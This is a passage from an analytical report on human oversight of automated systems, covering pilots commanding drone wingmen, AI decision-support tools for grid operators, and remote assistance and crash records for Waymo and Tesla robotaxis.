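In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of the new wingmen, Anduril's YFQ-44A drone, for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares the pilot to a quarterback who gives high-level directions. F-22s will be the first fighters to control these drones in service, using added tablets.

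Each of the F-22 flights paired one pilot with one drone, so they provide little evidence about the larger teams the Air Force plans. The announcements list the orders the drone carried out, but not how long the pilot spent looking at the tablet, how many orders needed correcting, or how controlling the drone affected the pilot's own flying. A tablet may work well on the way to a fight and badly during hard turns, when the pilot's hands are on the controls. This would fit the theoretical prediction that pilots will struggle when fighting starts, but the demonstrations do not test that prediction.

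Other parts of the programme had also moved beyond engineering tests. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics, flew a series of YFQ-44A sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the drones would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Large exercises are useful for studying teams because other people's actions disrupt the plan, which usually doesn't happen in a demonstration.

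General Atomics had resumed flights of its YFQ-42A by late May 2026 after an interruption, according to Defense Advancement's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, Inc*. The interruption is relevant to teaming if the cause was the autonomy software or the pilot's link to it, but not if it was, for example, an engine fault. To judge reliability, outsiders would need the number of flights and failed orders as well as the list of milestones.

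The range of machines that pilots might have to learn is growing. Northrop Grumman did not win a production contract in June, but its Talon Blue design had flown by October, Rogoway reported in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (2026). Six companies are competing to supply autonomy software, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). The trade site Airforce Technology reported in October that Airbus and Kratos had completed the first European flight of their U740 Valkyrie.

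The orders can also come from someone outside a fighter. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a test by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works in which an air controller directed AI-flown L-29 training jets in a mock air battle, with pilots aboard for safety. A controller has more attention to spare than a fighter pilot, but is further from the fight and depends more on the radio.

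### Orders for a wingman that cannot ask

With a task-based command, such as an order to patrol an area marked on the tablet, the pilot tells a wingman what to achieve and leaves the flying to its software. This demands less of the pilot's attention. It also works over a poor radio link, because a task fits into one short message that can usually arrive a few seconds late without causing trouble, whereas steering by hand needs a continuous exchange of data.

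Sometimes there is no link at all. An enemy may jam it, or the pilot may stop transmitting because radio signals can give away her position. The wingman then has to act on prior intent, meaning whatever the pilot told it before contact ended. An order that might survive this has to cover much more than the task. For example:

- Task: find the radar in this area and record its position.
- Limits: stay north of the river and do not fire.
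- End: leave at 14:40, or earlier if fuel falls to 30%.
- If contact is lost: continue for five minutes, then fly to the meeting point.

Without a link the pilot can't update these instructions, and they go out of date quickly. Two minutes after the link drops, an enemy fighter flying at 300 metres per second could be anywhere within 36 kilometres of its last known position. More detailed instructions help only with changes the pilot foresaw. Stensrud and colleagues identified the same weakness in fixed roles.

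Software with a model of an order's purpose could adapt the order more sensibly. Linköping University in Sweden is studying how to model intent between pilots and uncrewed wingmen, but the project is still in the first stage of design (*Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*). Centaur's Gripen runs without outside command data tested a related problem, though a pilot in the same cockpit could correct the software.

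The choice is harder when the wingman is armed. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the US Air Force emphasised that people kept oversight of weapon release. Engineers had first checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely over the data link. An enemy could disarm the wingman by jamming that link if every shot needs a pilot's approval. If the pilot approves shots in advance, the wingman has to identify its target correctly on its own. Misidentification has killed friendly aircrew before, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Commanders could restrict advance approval to areas where they expect no friendly or civilian aircraft, but the wingman would then be relying on a forecast made before it lost contact.

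## Trials of AI advice in power-grid control rooms

A few transmission system operators now use software that suggests how to relieve overloaded lines. The best-documented example is a Dutch tool called GridOptions. Operators found it easy to use, but nobody tested how they would respond to bad advice. Most other research on AI for control rooms tests algorithms on simulated grids without operators.

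### The operator's task

Operators have to keep the frequency stable, the current in every line below the level at which the line overheats, and voltages within a set range. The grid must also be able to keep working after the loss of any one line, transformer or power station. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service.

Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW). If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the N-1 rule limits the pair to 100 MW in total. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with the Dutch operator TenneT, operators may temporarily exceed this limit and accept the equivalent of 120 MW on such a pair, knowing that if one line failed, the other would be overloaded by 20%.

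They have three main remedies for an overload:

- Rerouting: they change how lines connect at a substation, so that power takes another path. This costs very little.
- Redispatch: they pay power stations to change their output. This takes longer, because they have to contact the producers.
- Giving up redundancy: they isolate part of the grid, which relieves the overload but leaves that part exposed to the next failure.

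Relays deal with short circuits within milliseconds, but an overloaded line may take minutes to heat up. This gives an operator time to act before automatic equipment disconnects the line and its power shifts to other lines, overloading them. The large blackouts of 2003 and 2025 spread because disconnections set off further disconnections.

AI advice fits into the period from about a day before a problem to the last few minutes. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define a "last time to decide" for each possible action:

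$$\text{last time to decide} = \text{deadline} - \text{time the action needs to take effect}$$

For example, suppose a line will disconnect at 10:20. If a power station needs 15 minutes to reduce its output, the operator has to order the reduction by 10:05. If rerouting the power takes 2 minutes, that decision can wait until 10:18. But if software needs 5 minutes to find a route and the operator needs 3 minutes to check it, she has to start the software by 10:10.

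The most urgent decision may therefore be about a problem that is still far off. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* describes an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees two possible failures ahead. One could happen at about 9:00, and three remedies would still be available afterwards. The other could happen at about 8:30, but its only remedy is preventive, and the operator has just a couple of minutes to start it. A useful assistant would put the 8:30 problem first, even if the 9:00 one would cause a larger overload.

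### An overload that nobody had forecast

Koster observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and described how one of them dealt with an overload that the forecast had not predicted. When a line reached 110% of its limit, the operator watched it and looked for a backup plan. At 120%, alarms went off. He simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough, and redispatch would have taken too long.

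He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but also the protection against a further failure. With this temporary fix in place, he arranged for two producers to reduce their output. Meanwhile, he looked for the cause and found that a facility that had declared zero output was producing 70 MW.

GridOptions played no part in this because it works from forecasts, and the forecast contained no overload. A simple program that compared declared with measured output might have helped more, by identifying the facility before the operator had searched several systems. Koster suggests using AI for this kind of check, since forecasts ran only every one to three hours and operators had to find the discrepancies themselves.

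During an overload, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts showing how heavily each line was loaded, and information about longer-term issues got in the way. This supports the theoretical prediction that advice is harder to use when operators are already struggling to understand the grid. But the evidence comes from one control room, and nobody compared how operators performed with and without advice.

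### How GridOptions works

GridOptions searches for ways to reroute power through a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid that has nine controllable substations. At a substation, lines connect to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two junctions, which changes how power flows through the surrounding lines.

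An operator could not try every combination of substation layouts by hand. If each of the nine substations had ten possible layouts, nine of which had an open coupler, there would be a billion combinations. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at a time, which would reduce the number to 64,234.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the software turns these layouts into plans for the next day:

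1. It takes the forecasts of generation and consumption and quickly estimates the flow on each line, for every allowed layout and every time step. It repeats this for the failure of each element.
2. It discards layouts that would cause overloads and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
3. It links layouts into plans for the whole day, giving different weights to low line loading and to few switching actions.
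4. It groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
5. It checks these plans with the more accurate simulator that operators already use.
6. The operator compares the plans in a table, looks at the affected lines and switches, and chooses one. People then carry out the switching.

The table below shows three invented plans, with the highest loading that any line would reach after a single failure.

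| Plan | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | Layout changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal layout throughout | 90% | 115% | 95% | 0 |
| Alternative layout throughout | 98% | 96% | 99% | 0 |
| Alternative layout at 09:00 only | 90% | 96% | 95% | 2 |

The normal layout causes an overload at 09:00. To choose between the other two plans, the software could add up each plan's loadings, add $c$ points for each change of layout, and pick the lower total. Keeping the alternative layout throughout would total 293 points and using it for one hour would total $281 + 2c$, so the second plan is better if $c$ is less than 6. Operators may disagree about how much a switching action should count, so GridOptions tries many weights and shows them several plans.

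The first version of GridOptions is a search program that does not learn from data. Its developers found that plans, often quite simple ones, could reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A 15% reduction would bring a line from 115% of its limit to 98%. The 10–20% estimate comes from simulations based on forecasts, so it shows what the plans could achieve if operators used them and the forecasts were right.

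TenneT's first deployed version tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The full search for new plans took too long, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they could trust it. Developers ran the full search separately on past days and updated the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This gave up some possible improvement so that operators would already understand the plans they were given.

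### What the tool lacks

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, list several missing pieces. The most important is probably an estimate of uncertainty. In the table above, both alternatives to the normal layout appear safe. But if forecasts of line loading had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a line forecast to reach 99% would have about a 40% chance of exceeding its limit, compared with 16% for a line forecast to reach 96%. An operator who saw these figures might accept the two extra switching actions.

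Operators also can't enter their own plan and compare it with the software's suggestions. Being able to do so would be useful when they have information that the software lacks, such as that a switch has been unreliable. It would also let them practise finding solutions, which might slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which information flows both ways. A day ahead, when forecasts may disagree, the operator would ask for plans that work under more than one of them. Later, she would lock the parts of a plan she liked and ask the software to improve the rest. In an emergency, she would limit the search to one region and less than five minutes, and get a single plan to carry out. The designs are based on observations in the control room,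 and operators have not yet tried them in a controlled test.

Work on the underlying search is further along. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that enumerates the options exactly and another that improves candidate plans by a process modelled on evolution. Better algorithms could make it practical to cover more substations, but operators would then have more unfamiliar plans to check.

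### Tests with operators

In a 2025 evaluation, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* reports that every operator completed 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

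Three of the operators then did larger tasks while the researchers recorded them. The operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The workload score probably reflects the test more than the tool, since these operators had no emergency to handle at the same time. The researchers had also chosen two of the three because they had done so well in the first part.

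The recordings showed 20 steps, from opening the tool to checking which switches to operate. Operators sometimes skipped the last two because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping them saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but it could cause a mistake after an update if a new plan resembled an old one.

Task success measured whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they chose good plans. The test also included no poor recommendations, so it can't show whether offering several plans protects operators from automation bias. Viebahn and colleagues recommend testing this. Seeing several plans might encourage operators to think about trade-offs, but if every plan uses the same wrong forecast, comparing them won't reveal the error.

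With so few users, a convincing test would need many decisions from each. If each of the eight operators saw one bad plan and rejected it, the true rate of accepting bad plans could still plausibly be as high as 31%. If each saw ten bad plans and rejected them all, the upper limit would fall to about 4%, assuming the decisions were independent. Researchers would have to mix the bad plans with many good ones, because operators who expected a trick would check more carefully than usual.

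Testing whether GridOptions changes operators' skill would take longer. Researchers could ask operators to solve overloads without the tool before they start using it and again a year later, then compare their results with those of colleagues who had not used it. The evaluation of GridOptions provides a baseline for usability but not for unaided skill.

GridOptions is one of several tools for optimising grid layouts. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found such tools, some operational and some partially developed, at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but said the technology was still at an early stage.

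### From adviser to autopilot

Operators can also ignore advice that takes too long to use. Swissgrid, NESO's Swiss counterpart, developed a tool that recommended when to activate reserve power and which offers to buy. Swissgrid (2026) reports that operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. The company brought interns into the control room to help operators use it more.

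It then turned the adviser into an autopilot, which went into operation between January and May 2025. The software now predicts how much reserve power the grid will need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them by itself. Operators regularly check the results.

This task suits automation better than handling many overloads does, because the decision comes up repeatedly and the software can judge offers by price. But operators now monitor the decision instead of making it, so they may become less prepared to take over. Swissgrid calls the autopilot a success but gives no figures for errors, interventions or operators' skill. Its experience mainly shows that low use of an advisory tool doesn't necessarily mean the advice is bad.

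### AI4REALNET: grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded project that develops AI for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. TenneT and the French grid operator RTE take part, along with railway companies, Portugal's air traffic organisation and research institutes. Its framework has three modes:

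- AI-assisted human control: software analyses the situation and may suggest actions, but a person decides and acts. GridOptions works this way.
- Co-learning: people and software can both make decisions, and each learns from the other. If an operator rejects a plan because a crew is working at a substation, for example, the software could take this into account next time.
- Full AI control: software carries out whole functions by itself, while a person decides which functions to use. People also certify that the system meets standards for trustworthy AI.

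Leyli-abadi and colleagues want tools to move through these modes gradually, after proving reliable. In the third mode, operators would still need to be able to take detailed control after a fault, despite the lack of practice that worried Bainbridge.

Researchers discussed scenarios with the organisations that run the three networks to find out what the networks have in common. In each network, people choose from a very large number of possible actions, work with uncertain forecasts, coordinate with others and balance conflicting goals. They can act before a problem occurs or wait and respond to it. The table shows how the details differ.

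| | Power grid | Railway | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example task | Relieve an overloaded line | Reschedule trains after a delay | Divide airspace between controllers |
| Possible actions | Reroute power, change generation, use batteries | Change a train's speed, route or platform | Split or merge sectors |
| Main limits | Line temperature, voltage and stability | Track capacity and a dense timetable | Controllers' workload, staff and available airspace |
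| Who decides | A lead operator set by rules agreed in advance | Several operators together | Usually one supervisor or controller |
| Test environment | Grid2Op | Flatland | BlueSky |

The researchers could use the same three modes and general description of decisions for every network, but they needed a separate simulator for each, with its own actions, limits and measures of harm. They found railways and air traffic the most alike, probably because both involve separate vehicles that people can delay or reroute, whereas electricity redistributes itself through the grid as soon as a line disconnects. A method for rescheduling trains may therefore transfer more easily to aircraft than to power grids.

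Leyli-abadi and colleagues applied the framework to GridOptions by marking which of the framework's recommended functions the tool had. This makes the framework a useful checklist for designers, but the comparison doesn't show that adding the missing functions would improve operators' decisions.

The project's tests were still mostly technical. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official summary of work up to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, along with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project had written procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, but the summary gives no results from them. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists 20 publications, most of them about algorithms. Only one, the GridOptions evaluation, is clearly a test with working grid operators.

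In February 2026, the project's coordinator, Bessa (2026), said in *AINETUS* that the partners planned to connect the grid components at RTE in April. One component is meant to predict when an AI agent will fail. If it warns operators early enough, they could start on a problem themselves while they still have several remedies to choose from. A test should count false alarms as well as the failures it catches, because operators may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

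### Language models for grid studies

Engineers at grid operators spend much of their time on studies, such as simulating what would happen if a line failed during planned maintenance. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE has begun to connect language models to its simulation software. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, and a planning agent breaks it into steps. Once the engineer approves the plan, other agents run the simulations and summarise the results for the engineer to check.

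The simulator calculates the power flows, so the language model doesn't have to estimate them, but the model could still set up the wrong study. For example, if it didn't account for a line that was already out for maintenance, the simulator would calculate the flows correctly, but for a grid with that line in service. Engineers could catch this more easily if the plan listed the assumed state of the grid as well as the steps.

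Large studies also produce more results than a language model can handle at once, so RTE's software filters and combines them. The details remain available on request, but the engineer may never ask about a result that the filter removed. The software can also export each study as a program, so that a colleague can run it again without the language model.

In preliminary tests, an agent completed an N-1 study on standard test grids and on grids as large as RTE's real one. Picault and Goubet give no success rate, but plan to measure performance and run user studies later. Those studies should include plans with wrong assumptions, since an engineer who approves every plan adds little protection. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but approving plans works as oversight only if the engineer notices problems in them.

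Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found inadequate human oversight and a lack of standard tests in research on AI agents for power systems, vehicles and drones, computing centres and communication networks. They argue that making agents trustworthy is the same problem in all of these fields. That is plausible for record-keeping, restricting what an agent can do and testing it against faults, but less so for human approval, because the time available differs so much. A grid study can often wait an hour for an engineer to check it, while an overloaded line may leave only a few minutes.

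## The record of systems in daily use

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the machine will need help and knows the right answer, but evidence from daily use is limited to what operators record and publish, either voluntarily or because they must. Robotaxis have the fullest public record, because US companies must report crashes and one of them also publishes its mileage. The record for fighters is mainly a count of aircraft saved by one automatic system. Information about drones in combat comes mostly from the armed forces that fly them.

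### How a robotaxi gets help

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, then decides whether to act on the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team in the United States handles harder jobs, such as working with emergency services. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

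In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, the same ratio as in the earlier queueing example. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, so each assistant on duty covered about 340 miles of driving per hour. An assistant who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could have answered one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must have been lower, but the staffing figure isn't enough to determine whether requests came every 10 miles or every 1,000.

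*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, Waymo would then need about 470 assistants on duty. If the cars come to request help less often, it could manage with fewer on an ordinary day.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published in March, summarises their answers. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how busy the assistants are or how many more cars they could support.

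Most of the companies did give figures for the delay in the connection between car and assistant.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for staff in the US, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No average or worst case given |

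Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Using staff abroad adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip between a Waymo car and its assistant. This matters little when the car is stopped, because a person needs several seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene. It could matter more if the car were moving, or if a pedestrian stepped out just as the answer arrived. The companies say their cars would reject advice that had become unsafe, and several said their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time.

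About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad. Waymo says publicly that all assistants must hold a driving licence, but Markey's office found that those abroad need only a licence from the country where they work. The test for a foreign licence does not cover American rules, such as when to stop for a school bus. However, federal investigators have described only one assistant's wrong answer in detail, and that assistant was working in Michigan.

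### When the remote person drives

Tesla allows remote staff to drive the car as a last resort. In a letter to Markey quoted in eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, the company said that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so even a delay that short could matter near a kerb or barrier.

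At least three Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both crashes happened in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor and no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitors could see the obstacles directly, but they had asked for help and the remote operators were driving. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash, in Houston.

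Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports involved remote driving, which presumably makes up a tiny share of its miles. Operators take over only when a car is already in difficulty, which may help explain why this rate looks high. Tesla has not published how many of these manoeuvres ended well.

The two Austin cases also became public late. Companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on a form with a field for who was driving. Tesla did not mark either crash as remotely driven in that field. It mentioned the remote operators only in the written descriptions, which it kept confidential until May 2026.

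### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns to cross. The cars can do this without help, but during the outage they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm their choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages.

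The cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. They sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped until they received responses, adding to traffic jams on streets where police were already directing traffic. City officials urged people to stay at home. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves to keep the roads clear for emergency vehicles.

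The confirmation checks may not have been much work in total. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 hours, which February's 70 assistants could have finished in 50 minutes. The backlog therefore probably came from requests bunching together, or from answers that took much longer than usual in gridlocked streets. Cars stuck behind other cars may also have needed help for new reasons. Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the number of stranded cars and the longest wait, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

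The episode fits the queueing models' prediction of clustered waits, but a precise test would require the missing figures.

Waymo's main remedy was to tell its cars when there is a power cut in the area, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. One message to the whole fleet can then replace thousands of separate answers from assistants. However, this means less human checking of the cars' decisions when traffic is unusually confused. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants' answers had prevented a mistake. If they had nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks caused long delays for little benefit.

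Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and to keep updating the training it gives to firefighters, police and other first responders. But giving cars information about power cuts would not help much if a flood or an earthquake caused the next surge of requests. Cars could limit the disruption in a wider range of emergencies by leaving the traffic lane, where possible, before waiting for an answer. The assistants would be just as busy, but the waiting cars would block fewer streets.

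### A wrong answer about a school bus

The San Francisco backlog delayed the assistants' answers. In Austin a few weeks later, an assistant answered in time but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which carry stop signs, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB describes what happened next:

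1. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles overtook the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

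Nobody was hit. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and only one of them was a Waymo.

The car had correctly stopped before it asked the assistant, and the assistant's answer led it to break the law. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, but this one did not. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't include what the assistant could see or how long they looked.

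Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. A slow connection is unlikely to explain the assistant's answer, because the bus was displaying its signals before the car sent its question and its stop arms were still out after the assistant replied. The assistant's location makes it less likely that they held only a foreign licence. The passing traffic may have made the bus look as if it was not loading, but the NTSB's account does not confirm this.

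The question's wording may also have been part of the problem. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that its signals were off. A wrong "Yes" from an assistant makes the car wait longer than it needs to, while a wrong "No" lets it drive past children who may be crossing the road. A safer design might accept one "Yes" but require a second assistant to confirm a "No" before the car acts on it. This would help less if both assistants saw the same unclear picture.

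Errors that are rare per request can still be frequent across a large fleet. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and send a request for help every 40 minutes. Assistants would answer 45,000 requests a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce four or five wrong answers daily, most of which would probably cause only a delay or a detour. A single documented error therefore can't establish whether assistants are careless or very reliable.

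Waymo's software had earlier caused similar incidents by itself. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way. The rule against blocking such vehicles was older, but it began causing this error only after an August 2025 update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

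The fix did not end the incidents. The NTSB also began to examine a case from 25 March 2026 (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The January case shows that such an incident could happen even if the fix worked as intended, since new software for the cars can't stop an assistant from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA is still working out what caused the later incidents.

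### Crash rates of driverless cars

A robotaxi crash rate measures the combined performance of the cars and their remote assistants. It is difficult to compare with the rate for human drivers because the two groups don't report crashes to the same extent. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, however slight, whereas human drivers in the United States leave more than half of their crashes unreported.

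In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, cases that were not crashes, and cases off public roads or with the automation switched off, they had 736 crashes. They read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

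Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% lower. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the researchers' judgements about which crashes people would have reported.

The difference varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on just two Waymo crashes. The smaller difference in San Francisco may be partly due to underreporting. Injuries occurred in 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes there but in only 29% of those in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco never reach the database, making human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate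 in San Francisco was 76% lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The table shows Waymo's injury-crash figures beside those from the IIHS study.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS study, to December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

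The human rate in Waymo's comparison is two and a half times as high as in the IIHS comparison, partly because Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But Waymo's comparison also counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers excluded from the robotaxis' total, so the relative difference between robotaxis and human drivers is almost the same in both. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one method of counting, though the two comparisons are not fully independent because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

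Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would have expected from human drivers, or about three instead of 58. The IIHS study found no deaths in crashes involving Level 4 vehicles over 50 million miles, but that distance is too short for the result to mean much. Human drivers would have averaged about one fatal crash over the same distance, and at that rate there is roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

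Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside, which also affects the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues note that this could be a real benefit, but that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic. They also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe.

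Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Because 14 crashes is a small sample, the robotaxis' true average could be from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, which is still well below the figure for drivers. But the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash, and Fortune estimated part of the mileage.

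These rates exclude the failures in San Francisco and at the Austin school bus, because a car that blocks a street or breaks the law without hitting anything has not crashed. They also can't show how often a remote assistant contributed to a crash. The federal data that Teoh and colleagues used list Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator, although Waymo uses remote assistance. All the driverless cars listed with a remote operator or assistant belonged to Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and the database does not distinguish people who steer from people who advise.

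### Supervised driver assistance

Far more people use Level 2 systems, but the evidence about their safety is weaker. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), these systems carry different risks from driverless cars, such as flagging attention and misplaced trust. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence that Level 2 cars are safer than ordinary ones.

A simple comparison of crash rates can mislead if people use driver assistance mostly on safer roads. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and that assistance makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million assisted miles and 3.1 per million manual ones. Assistance would appear to prevent 58% of crashes, even though it prevents none. Drivers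 may also switch it off when traffic gets difficult, which adds the riskiest miles to the manual total.

A company also has to decide which crashes to count when the driver took over shortly before impact. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety figures for its "Full Self-Driving" system, which is Level 2 despite its name. These figures count crashes up to five seconds after the system disengages, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the system drifts towards a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits something else eight seconds later, a five-second window would leave out the crash, even though drivers in the road experiment described earlier took longer than five seconds to watch the road normally again. The 30-second window would count it, but also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the automation.

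Markey's office also asked whether Tesla misses crashes when a car has no connection or the impact damages its communication equipment. If so, Tesla might be most likely to miss the most violent crashes. To compare Level 2 driving with manual driving fairly, researchers would need the mileage driven with and without the system on each type of road, and the same rule for counting crashes in both.

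### A system that takes control from fighter pilots

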